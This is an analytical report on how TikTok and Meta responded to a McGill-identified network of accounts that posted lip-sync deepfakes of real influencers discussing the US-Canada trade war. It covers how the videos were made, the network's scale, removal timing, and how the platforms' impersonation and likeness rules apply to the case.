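# How TikTok and Meta responded to the trade-war deepfake accounts identified by McGill researchers

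## The accounts McGill found and how their videos were made

In the autumn of 2026, several hundred accounts on TikTok and Instagram posted videos that made real influencers appear to discuss the trade war between the United States and Canada. Whoever ran the accounts had copied clips from the influencers' own videos, added new voices and altered the mouths to match. Researchers at McGill University in Montreal exposed the accounts on 12 November 2026, and the next day TikTok said it had taken down accounts associated with the network, according to CTV News' *TikTok says it has taken down deepfake videos spreading trade falsehoods* (2026). Because Meta owns Instagram, the case falls under two companies' rules.

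A deepfake is video, image or sound made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Designing safeguards against deepfake deception in the digital age* (2026) attributes much of the danger to the way people tend to trust a face that shows feeling before they have thought about whether the footage is real. Many of the videos McGill found were lip-sync deepfakes, which keep real footage of a person and redraw only the mouth to match a new voice track.

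An AI avatar, by contrast, is an on-screen person generated entirely by AI, without footage of a real person. The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026) described many of them in April, including a blonde in braids on a farm at golden hour, a woman in a purple top in a wheelchair, and a woman in a red MAGA hat and aviator sunglasses, each of whom appeared on several accounts. A lip-sync deepfake has a victim who can complain that their face was stolen and an original video to compare it with, but an avatar has neither. The McGill findings rely heavily on such original videos.

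*Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (Digital Forensic Research Lab, 2025) describes an earlier deepfake of a real person, a 2025 video altered to show Prime Minister Mark Carney announcing car regulations that he had never announced. It began on TikTok, spread to X and drew millions of views. A prime minister's announcement is easy to check because a real one comes with a press release and news coverage. Viewers who doubt a video of an influencer giving an opinion about tariffs have no such record to check, so they have to go through the influencer's own feed.

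### The researchers and their report

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy is part of McGill's Max Bell School of Public Policy. It works on technology governance, information ecosystems and journalism, according to McGill University's *Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy* page. Its Media Ecosystem Observatory monitors political discussion on seven platforms, including TikTok and Instagram, and runs surveys. The Centre and the Observatory were once separate, and an announcement on the Centre's *Our Work* page names Anna Jahn as executive director of the merged organisation. The Observatory also coordinates a national research network on digital threats. Global Affairs Canada, the federal foreign ministry, funds that network, which some readers will consider relevant to research on foreign accounts aimed at Canadians.

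The Centre had done similar work before November. In April 2026 it found 20 YouTube channels promoting secession to Albertans. In June, *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel et al., 2026) described 340 Facebook pages, most of them run from Vietnam, that used AI to invent news stories and earned advertising money from the traffic.

The November findings come from the incident report *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026). Its byline lists eight researchers, but the publication record gives Ben Steel as the author. The researchers collected videos posted between 7 August and 4 November 2026, and all the accounts were still active when they checked again on 11 November.

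### The trade war and the autumn's votes

The trade war began in early 2025. Donald Trump, who had returned to office in January, threatened to annex Canada and put heavy tariffs on Canadian exports, including auto parts and metals, according to GZERO Media's *Spamouflage blitz muddies already murky waters*. By the autumn of 2026, Canadians were arguing about tariffs, boycotts and the economic fallout, while the two governments held tense trade talks. James Moore, a former Conservative cabinet minister, told Canadian television that September that Trump's posts were "making a mockery" of the trade relationship, according to CTV News' *Trump is ‘spewing out this AI slop’ against Canada on social media* (2026).

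Serapio (2026), in *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation*, reported for CTV News that the network's videos touched on several votes in the same season: a referendum in Alberta, provincial elections in Quebec and British Columbia, and the midterm elections in the United States. The timing is consistent with an attempt to sway the votes, but videos about the trade war drew 71% of the network's plays, which leaves at most 29% for the votes and everything else. Steel does not claim to know the network's purpose.

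### How large the network was

The network had at least 293 accounts, 257 on TikTok and 36 on Instagram. In the 90 days of data collection, they posted 3,201 videos, which drew 22.1 million plays. Canada was the subject of 84% of the videos.

A play is counted each time a video starts, so one person could add several to the total by watching different videos or replaying the same one. The most popular story, a "48-hour ultimatum" from Trump that never happened, accounted for 5.1 million plays, nearly a quarter of the total. The other most-watched videos that the researchers checked also contained clear falsehoods.

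Instagram had about one in eight of the accounts but 18% of the plays, or roughly four million. TikTok had the other 82%.

Activity grew quickly, from three active accounts posting two videos a day between them at the start of the period to 157 accounts posting 108 a day by the end. Even then, the average active account posted less than one video a day, and over the whole period the 293 accounts averaged about eleven videos each, so a single account's volume would not have looked unusual. By contrast, Lavigne and colleagues counted 355,296 posts on the Facebook pages since the start of 2025, with a peak of 3,919 in one day.

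The TikTok accounts had few followers. Steel found that most of their followers had registered in Canada (16,055) or the United States (14,467). That is about 30,500 followers for 257 accounts, or roughly 120 each, and followers in other countries could at most double the figure. Yet the average account collected around 70,000 plays, and its followers would have produced only a small fraction of those even if they had all watched every video. Either TikTok's recommendation system showed the videos to many people who didn't follow the accounts, or somebody inflated the play counts. The first seems likelier, and it matches what Cole Bennett, a Canadian creator whose face turned up in deepfakes, told Serapio about people researching the referendum: "these are the videos that are going up in their algorithm". The Facebook pages were a different kind of operation, with a median of 11,000 followers.

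### How the researchers linked the accounts

No list of the accounts existed, so the researchers built one by tracing the same video format, titles, captions and typos from account to account across both platforms.

A shared format is weak evidence of a connection, since thousands of unconnected people make videos of someone talking to the camera under a bold headline. An identical title is stronger evidence, although people copy headlines too. Shared typos are the strongest of the four clues. Two people writing independently about the same tariff may well choose similar words, but they are unlikely to make the same spelling mistake in the same place, so posts that share one probably come from the same text. One account could still have been copying captions from another, which makes a shared typo better evidence of common material than of a common owner. Showing that a single operation ran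 the accounts requires more evidence, including the posting times and account settings from which Steel concludes that the operators almost certainly worked outside North America.

Steel describes all the counts as probable underestimates because the network was still posting and expanding when collection stopped. At about 100 videos a day, it would have added some 800 more by the day of publication, and the older videos could have kept gaining plays. The search method probably lowered the counts too, because it started from known accounts and looked for similar ones. It could easily have missed any accounts the same operators ran in another style, with fresh captions and cleaner spelling.

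### The Raven video, step by step

On 17 June 2026 the American creator Ashley Hetherington posted a four-minute TikTok about dating as a Christian woman. On 25 October an Instagram account called Raven, which Instagram labels as based in China, posted a reel in which Hetherington appears to discuss Canada's job losses, US tariffs and Alberta's referendum.

Raven's operator made the reel from the first 21 seconds of her video, replacing her voice with an AI voice reading a script about Canada. AI often wrote the network's scripts too. The new narration was much longer than the stolen clip, so the operator looped the clip forward and then backward until it filled 200 seconds. Each pass started on the frame where the previous one ended, so her head never jumped. A viewer who watched closely might notice her repeating the same small movements every 42 seconds.

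Hetherington was talking about dating in the original footage, and every second pass played in reverse, so her lips did not match the new narration. An AI tool redrew her lips and lower face to follow the new voice. Because the narration continued while the footage repeated, each pass needed different mouth movements over the same head, hair and hands.

The researchers played the two videos side by side, in step, and the difference shows at once. They also measured it. A video frame is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds numbers for brightness and colour. One can take the part of the frame that shows the hair, pair each pixel in the original with the pixel in the same position in the copy, and calculate how closely the two sets of numbers rise and fall together. In its standard form, Pearson's correlation, the calculation is:

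r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the values of one pixel in the two videos, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over that part of the frame. Identical pictures score 1, and unrelated pictures score about 0.

Over the 21 seconds that Raven copied, the median correlation was 0.90 for the hair, 0.84 for the eyes and 0.61 for the mouth. The hair and eye correlations show that the footage is Hetherington's own, because neither a lookalike nor Hetherington on another day would match every strand of hair and every blink for 21 seconds. The scores are most likely below 1 because the copy was downloaded, edited and uploaded again, and each step can remove some detail.

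The hair and eyes are a useful control because they went through the same handling as the mouth. If compression were the whole explanation, the mouth's score should have been close to theirs. It was far lower, so something changed the mouth in particular. The score was still well above zero, which is not surprising because the redrawn mouth sits in the same place, in the same light, with the same skin around it.

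A talking mouth moves more than hair does, so a slight error in lining up the two videos would lower the mouth's correlation more. That may account for some of the gap, but it can't explain the difference in sound, which the correlations don't measure. The clearest evidence that Hetherington never gave this talk about Alberta is the June video itself, in which she speaks in her own voice on another subject during the same 21 seconds. The dates also show which video came first, which the correlations could not.

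### One clip, many scripts

An operator who has a usable clip needs only a new script to make another video. Between 23 and 30 October, another Instagram account posted six reels, all made from one clip of the creator Andrei Jikh. His head, eyes and shoulders move the same way in all six, but his mouth moves differently in each. Jikh appears to say in one reel that Canada's economy is collapsing, and in another that Canada is building a future beyond the United States.

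An operator trying to persuade Canadians of one thing would be unlikely to publish both. The contradiction would make more sense if the operator was testing scripts to see which drew an audience, or did not care which side viewers took as long as the subject was divisive. Steel found no visible way for the network to earn money, which would be the obvious motive for seeking an audience. In this respect, the network differs from the Facebook pages.

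The reason for choosing these faces is just as unclear. Hetherington's original had nothing to do with politics, but Bennett, 29, posts videos about Alberta, Canada and the United States that his hundreds of thousands of followers comment on, share and argue over. A fake video of him talking about the referendum would have looked like an ordinary post.

Serapio gives the size of that following, but the commenting and arguing is only an assumption about how a political audience behaves. Serapio does report that some of Bennett's followers noticed the fakes in October and sent them to him. Bennett said that some of the fakes showed his face while an AI voice spoke a script he had never written. Those followers knew his voice and his views, but most people who saw the network's videos in a feed did not. They also got little help from TikTok, whose AI label appeared on only 4% of the videos built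 on real creators' footage.

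## What was removed, and how quickly

TikTok's response became public on Friday 13 November 2026, the day after McGill published its report. CTV News reported the takedown at 11:33 a.m. Eastern time, referring to deepfake videos in its headline and to accounts associated with the network in its summary.

If TikTok removes a video, the account can post another the same afternoon. Banning the account removes everything on it, and the operator has to open or buy a new account. Removing a whole network is harder, because the platform has to find every account the same people run, including any that outside researchers missed, and then stop those people from coming back.

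"Accounts" is probably the right word. Removing accounts would also have removed their videos, which would make both the headline and the summary accurate, whereas the summary would be wrong if TikTok removed only videos. But the wording could cover ten accounts or all 257, and neither the number removed nor the rule TikTok applied is known.

The number matters because the accounts were largely interchangeable. They shared a format, titles and captions, so any that stayed online could keep posting the same material.

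The rule TikTok applied would show what it had concluded about the accounts. The company has separate rules on impersonation, AI labels and covert influence operations, its term for coordinated accounts that mislead people about who they are to sway public discussion. A ban for missing AI labels would mean only that TikTok agreed the videos were fake, while a ban for covert influence would mean that it had checked its own records, which contain far more than outsiders can see, and agreed that the accounts were connected. That would independently support McGill's main finding.

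TikTok has given more detail about other removals. On 6 October it announced that it had removed more than 45,000 videos for breaking its election-integrity policies between June and September, ahead of Israel's election. It also reported removing 1,431 accounts that impersonated Israeli candidates and officials, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *TikTok removes 45,000 videos in crackdown on pro-Iran election interference* (2026). TikTok had months to compile those figures and only about a day to respond to McGill, so it could still publish a fuller count for the Canadian case.

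### Meta and the Instagram accounts

There is no confirmation that Meta removed any of the network's 36 Instagram accounts, and it is unclear whether the company has commented on them publicly. TikTok's statement does not apply to these accounts.

Steel linked to Raven's Instagram profile and gave the handle of the account that posted the six Andrei Jikh reels, so Meta could have looked up at least those two accounts from 12 November. It is unknown whether the researchers also gave Meta the other 34 accounts.

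Outsiders have prompted Meta to act on AI-made Instagram accounts before, although descriptions of its response tend to be vague. One group flagged more than 70 accounts featuring AI-generated "rabbis" who promoted antisemitic tropes. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Fake AI Rabbis Spread Antisemitic Tropes in Coordinated TikTok Campaign* says Meta took action to stop their spread. The Movement worked with Meta on the case, so it has a reason to present the outcome as a success. "Action" could also mean either bans or just fewer recommendations.

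A BBC investigation in March 2026 is closer to the McGill case because it involved both platforms. It found TikTok and Instagram accounts that used sexualised AI-generated Black women to promote explicit content without disclosing the use of AI. TikTok banned around 20 accounts and Meta began an investigation, according to OECD's *TikTok and Instagram Ban Accounts for Unlabeled, Exploitative AI-Generated Black Female Avatars* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-written summary. The entry's title says both platforms banned accounts, but its summary attributes bans only to TikTok. Firstpost's *TikTok bans accounts using AI-manipulated videos of social media users* (2026) says the people behind the accounts manipulated images and videos of real users, much as the operators in the McGill case did.

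In both cases TikTok quickly announced removals, while the outcome on Instagram stayed unclear. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Meta could have removed accounts without announcing it. It is also unclear whether Meta removed the 340 Facebook pages that Lavigne and colleagues described in June 2026.

### Takedown or deletion

An account can vanish because the platform removed it or because its operator deleted it, and the two can look the same from the outside. For example, the New York Times counted at least 304 pro-Trump avatar accounts on TikTok from January 2026 onward, many of which later vanished, according to Media Confidential's *Fake Avatars Flooding Social Media* (2026). TikTok may have banned them, but their operators may equally have deleted them when the press started asking questions or when the accounts stopped drawing viewers, so the disappearances alone are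 not evidence that TikTok enforced anything.

Operators can have good reasons to clear out an account themselves. In *Slopaganda*, McGill's study of the 20 YouTube channels that promoted Alberta's secession, Ross, Steel and colleagues (2026) saw operators wipe channels during the research and restart them on unrelated subjects, in one case true crime. The researchers explain that platforms often treat older accounts as more trustworthy, so buying and rebranding an existing account can be better than opening a new one. A viewer might think YouTube had punished a wiped channel when its operator still had an old account in good standing.

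TikTok said that it had taken down accounts in the McGill network itself, though the operators may have deleted others after the report came out. On Instagram, it is harder to tell who removed an account. If Raven's profile went blank, that would not show that Meta had acted unless Meta said so.

Only the platforms have the records to show which accounts they removed and which the operators abandoned. Ross and colleagues asked YouTube to share the creation and ownership history of the channels they had flagged. TikTok and Meta could resolve these cases by releasing similar records, with the date and reason for each removal.

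### How fast TikTok acted

TikTok took anywhere from one day to 98 days to respond, depending on where the count begins.

| Starting point | Date (2026) | Time to TikTok's reported statement | What the interval measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First video the researchers found | 7 August | 98 days | How long the network ran before TikTok reported any action |
| Last check that all 293 accounts were active | 11 November | 2 days | The period in which TikTok removed accounts on McGill's list |
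| McGill publishes its report | 12 November | 1 day | Response to publicity |
| Someone alerts TikTok | Unknown | Unknown | Response to notice |

The two-day figure is the most reliable. Every account on McGill's list was online when checked on 11 November, so any that TikTok removed came down between then and the morning of 13 November. The one-day figure is only a guess at how long the removals took, because some could have happened before publication.

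The 98-day figure is accurate for the network as a whole but misleading for most of its accounts. Only three accounts were active at the start, compared with 157 at the end of data collection. Active accounts posted an average of roughly 0.7 videos a day at both points, and at that rate the average account would take about 16 days to post its 11 videos.

The average account had therefore been posting for a little over two weeks when data collection ended on 4 November, and for about 25 days by the time of TikTok's statement if it kept posting. This rough estimate assumes that the posting rate stayed near 0.7 in between, and it excludes any time an account sat unused before its first video. It is still much closer than 98 days to how long a typical account had been posting, and TikTok could hardly have been expected to recognise a network from three accounts.

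TikTok could have been expected to notice the accounts by late October. On 14 July, 24 days before the network's first known video, it announced that it would test ways of detecting accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, financial advice and medicine (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*). The network posted AI-scripted political videos in bulk, and every account on the McGill researchers' list was still running four months later. The test may not have extended to Canada, or it may have been designed to detect accounts that post dozens of times a day, which this network's accounts did not do.

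TikTok holds the text of every caption on its service, including the repeated captions that exposed the network. A computer can easily find repeats, but it is harder to decide which ones point to a coordinated network, because ordinary users copy one another's captions all the time and banning everyone who did so would remove a great many innocent people. McGill's researchers started with suspicious accounts and worked outward, which is easier than picking those accounts out of everything on TikTok.

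All 293 accounts were active on 11 November, which shows that TikTok had missed them but not how many related accounts it had already caught. Researchers who search a platform can find only what is still there. If TikTok had banned 50 related accounts in September, before anyone at McGill was looking, those accounts might never have made the list.

It is unclear whether the McGill researchers alerted TikTok or Meta before they published, so it is unknown how long either platform took to act once told about the accounts, which is the fairest test of responsiveness. If TikTok first saw the findings on 12 November, it acted quickly, within about a day. If it had the list a week earlier, it left every account running for most of that week and acted only when publication was close.

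Ordinary users may have warned TikTok even earlier. Cole Bennett told Serapio that his followers were sending him deepfakes of himself in October. If those videos came from the network, and if Bennett or any of his followers reported them through the app, TikTok had a warning some weeks before McGill's report. But each report would have been about a single video, and a moderator reviewing it would have had no reason to suspect hundreds of accounts.

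### What a week of delay costs

The network's 3,201 videos drew 22.1 million plays, or about 6,900 each. In early November, it was posting 108 videos a day. At that rate, each day of delay in removal would add roughly 750,000 plays, or about 5.2 million a week.

The calculation assumes that the operators keep posting at the same rate and that new videos get as many plays as old ones. It also counts all the plays a week's videos would eventually get, including those after the week ends.

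The average of 6,900 plays per video can mislead because a few hits may account for much of the total. The invented "48-hour ultimatum" drew 5.1 million plays. Without those, the average falls to about 5,300 and the weekly total to about 4.0 million. Most videos probably drew fewer plays than that, so a week without a hit would bring fewer plays, and a week with another hit like the ultimatum could bring twice as many.

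Other simplifications make the estimate too low. Many of the videos were only days old when the researchers counted their plays, and would probably have gained more. The older ones were also still online and collecting plays, which an account ban would have stopped. The network was growing too. Assuming a steady growth rate over the 90 days, its output doubled about every 16 days. If that had continued, the network would have posted nearly 900 videos the next week instead of 756.

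Because of this growth, the network posted far more videos in the last few weeks of delay than in the first few. If output had doubled steadily, about half of all the videos would have appeared in the final 16 days. If it had risen in a straight line, about a third would have. These two patterns would produce totals of roughly 2,400 and 4,950 videos. The actual total of 3,201 lies between them, so the true share was probably between a third and a half. A takedown around 20 October would have prevented all the videos from those final 16 days. A takedown in late August would have stopped the network when it had posted very little, but TikTok would also have had very little to find.

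Instagram had 18% of the network's plays. If Meta left all 36 accounts up and they kept that share of the earlier weekly total, they would get a little under a million plays a week.

### Other removals that followed outside reports

TikTok often removes accounts after a journalist or campaigner points them out. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, flagged a network of "isolation challenge" videos with 54.8 million views, about two and a half times the McGill network's total. TikTok then deleted 960 videos and banned more than 40 accounts. In April 2026, it removed hundreds of videos promoting hoax reward schemes after Indicator contacted the company.

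The Global Project Against Hate and Extremism (GPAHE) had to ask TikTok more than once before the platform removed 37 videos and seven accounts in October 2026. The removals followed "further reporting" by GPAHE and the Greek Helsinki Monitor, according to GPAHE's *Following Intervention, TikTok Removes 37 Videos Linked to White Supremacist Attacks* (2026). The videos included video-game recreations of mass shootings and material glorifying killers, which are much easier to recognise as violations than an influencer talking about tariffs.

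These cases have clearer results than the McGill case because each has at least a rough count. They are less useful for judging speed, since a fair comparison needs both the date TikTok received each complaint and the date it acted.

They also give a lopsided picture. A campaign group that gets accounts removed will publicise it, while accounts that TikTok catches early rarely make the news because few people have seen them. The Israeli figures work out at around 370 videos removed a day for four months, far more than reporters could have pointed out one by one, so TikTok evidently finds a great deal by itself. The outside reports all uncovered groups of accounts that its systems had missed, some with tens of millions of views.

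YouTube was slower than TikTok in the most similar Canadian case. When Ross and colleagues published their study of the secession channels on 21 April 2026, a YouTube spokesperson said the company was reviewing the channels and would remove anything that broke its rules, according to CP24's *Network of YouTube channels pushing U.S. annexation and Alberta secession narrative* (2026). The Star's *AI 'slopaganda' polluting Canada separatism conversation* (2026) reported that the channels were still posting videos a week later. The Media Ecosystem Observatory says they came down after "significant public attention", including coverage by the CBC and Canada's National Observer.

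The Observatory has an obvious interest in showing that publicity works, and YouTube had promised a review on the first day. But YouTube had the list of channels for at least a week while they kept posting, so it didn't lack information. It may have needed longer to decide whether the channels broke a rule. Some of them hired actors to read scripts, and objectionable opinions from a hired actor are harder to ban than a video that uses someone's face without permission and alters the mouth.

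### Whether removals last

McGill's earlier work on Facebook gives the most detailed evidence on removals. *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites* (Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues, 2025) followed 83 Facebook pages that ran fraudulent ads disguised as political news during Canada's 2025 federal election. Meta had removed 41% of the pages by the morning of 24 April and 55% by the end of that day. The share rose because new pages started advertising in the morning and Meta took many of them down by evening, after people reported them.

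Some pages lasted only hours, but the ads kept coming back. One fake CBC broadcast, with a deepfake of Mark Carney promoting an investment platform, appeared on 10, 11, 13 and 16 April. A fake CTV broadcast appeared on 10, 11 and 22 April. Each time, the advertisers had changed the video slightly, by zooming in or adding bands around the picture.

Small edits like these get around a common way of blocking repeat uploads. A platform can use a formula to turn a banned file into a short string of characters, called a hash, and then block any upload with the same hash. But if someone changes even one pixel, the hash changes and the video goes through. The researchers inferred from the pattern of edits that the advertisers were avoiding this kind of check.

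Videos from the accounts McGill researchers identified would have passed such a check without any extra effort by their makers. The six Jikh reels all came from one clip, but each was a different file with a different hash, so banning one would not have blocked the other five.

The accounts were also easy to replace. Three quarters of the Facebook pages that Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues examined had fewer than ten followers, since paid ads brought the audience. The TikTok accounts had only around 120 followers each, and TikTok's recommendations might help a replacement find viewers as they had the original. By contrast, the hoax-news accounts in Indicator's *101 TikTok accounts masquerading as real news spread misinformation to millions* had 5.5 million followers between them, about 54,000 each, so an operator who lost one would need time to rebuild its following.

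Removals did not put an end to hoax accounts. Before Indicator found the 101 accounts, TikTok had taken down many of the accounts and videos in Indicator's earlier reports, including a set of 88 accounts that used AI avatars of real journalists. Nothing ties all of these accounts to a single operator, and new people may have picked up a method that worked.

Something similar happened on YouTube. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) describes a group of channels aimed at Canadians, most of which YouTube suspended during the investigation. Less than a year later, Ross and colleagues counted 20 more with much the same material. Some of the newer channels used human presenters. According to Global News, these channels appeared in August 2025, a month after YouTube tightened its rules on mass-produced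 content. Ross and colleagues suspect that the channels hired actors in response to the new rules. The timing fits, although the channels could also have hired them to make the videos more convincing.

Public exposure did not stop Spamouflage, a propaganda campaign linked to China. RRM Canada, the Canadian government's foreign-interference monitoring unit, reported a Spamouflage deepfake campaign in the autumn of 2023. A nearly identical one began on 31 August 2024, with 100 to 200 new posts a day across X, Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, according to RRM Canada's *Canada targeted in a new Chinese transnational repression campaign linked to ‘Spamouflage’*. The second campaign was much larger than the first. No known evidence connects Spamouflage to the network McGill identified, which uses influencers' stolen faces to talk about tariffs and doesn't target Chinese-speaking critics in Canada.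 Spamouflage is relevant here because most of a year passed between its two campaigns.

There is no known sign so far that the network identified by McGill researchers has returned, but a few weeks without one is weak evidence that it has gone for good. The researchers' method would probably find new accounts from the same operators if they reused their old captions, typos included, but accounts with new captions and a different format might go unnoticed for months.

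The stolen footage would be harder to disguise. Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues recommended that Meta use AI to look for uploads that resemble known fakes, which would catch edited copies as well as exact ones. That approach suits the network's videos unusually well, because a system that had one Jikh reel on file could look for the same head making the same movements, even if the mouth moved differently.

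Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. In under an hour, the same researchers wrote a script that used a small, freely available AI model to sort 90 screenshots of ads. It recognised 94% of the political ads and 90% of those that showed politicians. But recognising a politician in an ad is much easier than proving that a video is fake, and a platform the size of TikTok would have to keep false alarms very rare. A similarity search would also flag fans, critics and news programmes that reuse a creator's clips legitimately, so people would still have to review the matches.

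On 20 November, a week after its statement on the McGill accounts, TikTok launched a deepfake-detection tool for public figures worldwide, according to CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). The launch came ahead of several European elections in 2027, and nothing indicates that the Canadian case prompted it. The tool could help politicians and celebrities find deepfakes of themselves that moderators have missed. It is unclear whether TikTok would count someone like Ashley Hetherington, who posts about dating, as a public figure.

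## Whether using a stranger's face counts as impersonation

Raven's reel showed Ashley Hetherington's face but did not use her name. Platforms tend to reserve the word "impersonation" for accounts that pretend to belong to a particular person, though many people would also use it for a reel like this. Platforms have separate rules on likeness, meaning a person's recognisable face, body or voice. A moderator applying an impersonation rule has to decide who the account is pretending to be, while one applying a likeness rule has to decide whose face is in the video and whether that person agreed to it.

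### TikTok's rules

The fullest wording of both rules is in an older document, TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* (March 2023). TikTok prohibited accounts that "pose as another real person or entity", for example by using someone's name, biographical details, content or image without disclosing it. It also prohibited accounts that presented an invented person with "a demonstrated intent to mislead". The penalty for either was an account ban, and TikTok could also ban any new accounts. Parody and fan accounts were allowed if the account name disclosed what they were.

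The likeness rule applied to AI-made or AI-altered media containing a real person's face or voice. One of TikTok's examples, a video of a real person speaking with their words changed, almost exactly described a lip-sync deepfake. The rule fully protected private adults and everyone under 18. It gave less protection to public figures, which TikTok defined as adults with a significant public role, such as politicians, business leaders and celebrities. An AI video of a public figure broke the rule only if it contained a political or commercial endorsement or violated another policy.

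That last condition protected public figures from undisclosed deepfakes, because posting a realistic AI video without disclosing the AI violated another policy. Such a video was against the rules whatever the public figure appeared to say. The person's fame made a difference only when the poster had disclosed the AI, and Steel found no disclosure in any of the network's videos.

TikTok has revised these rules repeatedly. In the version released in April 2024, TikTok (2024) made the need for consent explicit by barring the likeness of private adults "used without their permission". TikTok went further in the version that took effect in September 2025, saying it did not allow AI content that was "misleading about matters of public importance or harmful to individuals", even with a label, according to Briefly's *TikTok Updates Community Guidelines to Address AI Misinformation*.

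Another version of TikTok's guidelines was due on 24 September 2026, according to *Community Guidelines* (2026) by Too Long Didn't Read, which tracks changes to companies' terms. A second tracker, ConductAtlas (2026), captured a later version on 20 October. Because the network's output was growing, most of its videos went up after 24 September. The exact wording of the impersonation and likeness rules after that date is not established. The older versions show what TikTok has allowed and prohibited before, but the rules may have changed since.

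### Meta's rules

Meta's closest rule on likeness is in its Bullying and Harassment policy, under which it removes "unwanted manipulated imagery" of private adults. This protection does not cover adult public figures, according to Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026). Private individuals can report such images of themselves for removal, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026).

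Meta reads the rule narrowly. Its *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) says the rule does not protect people against "fabrication or misrepresentation of a person's actions or conduct". But lip-sync deepfakes are made to misrepresent what someone said. On this reading, a private person could find a fake of herself, report it correctly and still see Meta leave it up.

Meta also has a rule against accounts that impersonate people. Its wording in November 2026 is not established, so the table leaves it out.

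| Rule | What a moderator must find | Who may complain | Private people and public figures | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, impersonation (2023) | The account poses as a real person, or presents an invented one with intent to mislead | No limit stated | Same treatment | Account ban |
| TikTok, AI likeness (2023, with consent made explicit in 2024) | AI made or altered a real person's face or voice | No limit stated | Public figures have less protection | Removal of the post, with an account ban for repeated violations |
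| Meta, unwanted manipulated imagery (2026) | Someone manipulated the person's image, and the complaint is about more than false words or actions | The person shown | Adult public figures have no protection | Removal of the post |

If the rules let only the person shown complain, a fake can stay up simply because that person has never seen it. Hetherington could not have found Raven by searching for her own name, so she would probably have learned of the reel only if someone who knew her face had told her.

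TikTok relies less on complaints. TikTok (2025) reported that automated systems took down over 85% of the content it removed for breaking its guidelines, and that 99% of those removals came before anyone reported the content. But recognising Hetherington's face doesn't establish whether she agreed to the video. Some creators allow AI versions of themselves, which is a reasonable argument for asking the person shown before removing anything.

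### Raven and the six Jikh reels

Raven and the account that posted the Andrei Jikh reels were on Instagram, so Meta's rules applied to them. It is still worth checking the same videos against TikTok's rules, because most of the network's accounts were on TikTok and used the same methods.

Raven is a difficult case for an impersonation rule. The operator used Hetherington's image and content without disclosing it, and TikTok's 2023 wording listed both as ways of posing as someone. But the account did not claim to be Hetherington's. A viewer who recognised her might take Raven for her second account. A viewer who had never seen her would think that a woman called Raven was talking about tariffs, and so would be misled about the speaker without believing anything false about Hetherington.

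TikTok's ban on invented people fits better, because the operator had in effect created a woman called Raven and given her Hetherington's face. A moderator would still need evidence of intent to mislead, and the redrawn lips are good evidence only to someone who has found the original video.

YouTube's wording is narrower still. Under its *Harassment & cyberbullying policies*, using AI to copy a person's voice or likeness can count as impersonation when it makes the channel appear to be "owned or authorized by that individual". Raven probably wouldn't count as impersonation under this policy, because neither the name nor the subject pointed to Hetherington.

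The Jikh reels are even further from ordinary impersonation. Someone pretending to be Jikh would normally try to sound like him, or at least keep his opinions consistent. This account's operator used his face to present any script, even when it contradicted the previous reel.

A misinformation rule would not help much with these reels either. A fact-checker can show that Trump never issued a 48-hour ultimatum, but Jikh's apparent claim that Canada is building a future beyond the United States is an opinion that many real Canadians hold. To enforce the rule, a moderator would have to find a checkable falsehood in each of six scripts.

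TikTok's likeness rule avoids these problems. A moderator only needs to establish that the face is Jikh's, that AI altered his speech and that he did not agree. The result is the same whether the scripts are true, false or contradictory. The same applies to Raven, whatever name the operator chose.

Breaking a likeness rule can also lead to an account ban. TikTok bans accounts that repeatedly violate its rules and accounts dedicated to activity that breaks them. Posting six altered videos of one man in eight days would be a strong case for a ban on both grounds.

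Meta's rule would probably have failed in both cases. Even if Meta treated Hetherington and Jikh as private people, it did not count false words alone as "manipulated imagery". A likeness rule has to cover speech to be useful against lip-sync deepfakes.

Copyright is another possible ground for complaint, because the operators copied the creators' footage as well as their faces. TikTok's 2023 guidelines let people report videos that infringed their copyright, so Hetherington could have complained about her 21 seconds without arguing about identity. But copyright protects the owner of the footage, who may not be the person in it. It would help much less if someone's face came from a news interview filmed by a broadcaster.

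### The Oversight Board's decisions

On 17 September 2026, eight weeks before McGill published its report, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove two deepfakes from Facebook, one of which was based on such an interview. Meta set up the Board in 2020 to review its content decisions. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its wider recommendations do not.

The other deepfake, described in the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), showed a Labour councillor in Scotland. A Facebook user posted it in November 2025 in an album with a photograph of her at an anti-far-right protest. In the video, she appears to say that refugees are welcome even if they rape women. Her voice and face are slightly out of sync, which the Board took as a sign of fabrication. The album and video together received more than 5,000 views.

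The councillor and another person reported the video, and both appealed when it stayed up. No human at Meta reviewed it after the reports or the appeals. When the Board raised the case, Meta concluded that the video broke none of its rules and did not need an AI label. The councillor told the Board that she had also gone to the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed* (2026).

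A majority of the Board found that the video broke Meta's Hateful Conduct rules because it accused refugees, as a group, of serious crimes. Meta had argued that the video referred only to some refugees. A minority thought that the video targeted the councillor's supposed views and that political speech deserved more protection.

The use of the councillor's face alone would not have been enough to get the video removed. The Board agreed with Meta that elected officials are public figures, who get less protection under the bullying rules. A majority also found that the video did not meet the threshold for removal as misinformation but should have had a "High Risk AI" label. The Board would probably also have let a fake of her praising Trump's tariffs stay up with a label. The decision is therefore a weak precedent for the trade-war videos, even though the technique was similar.

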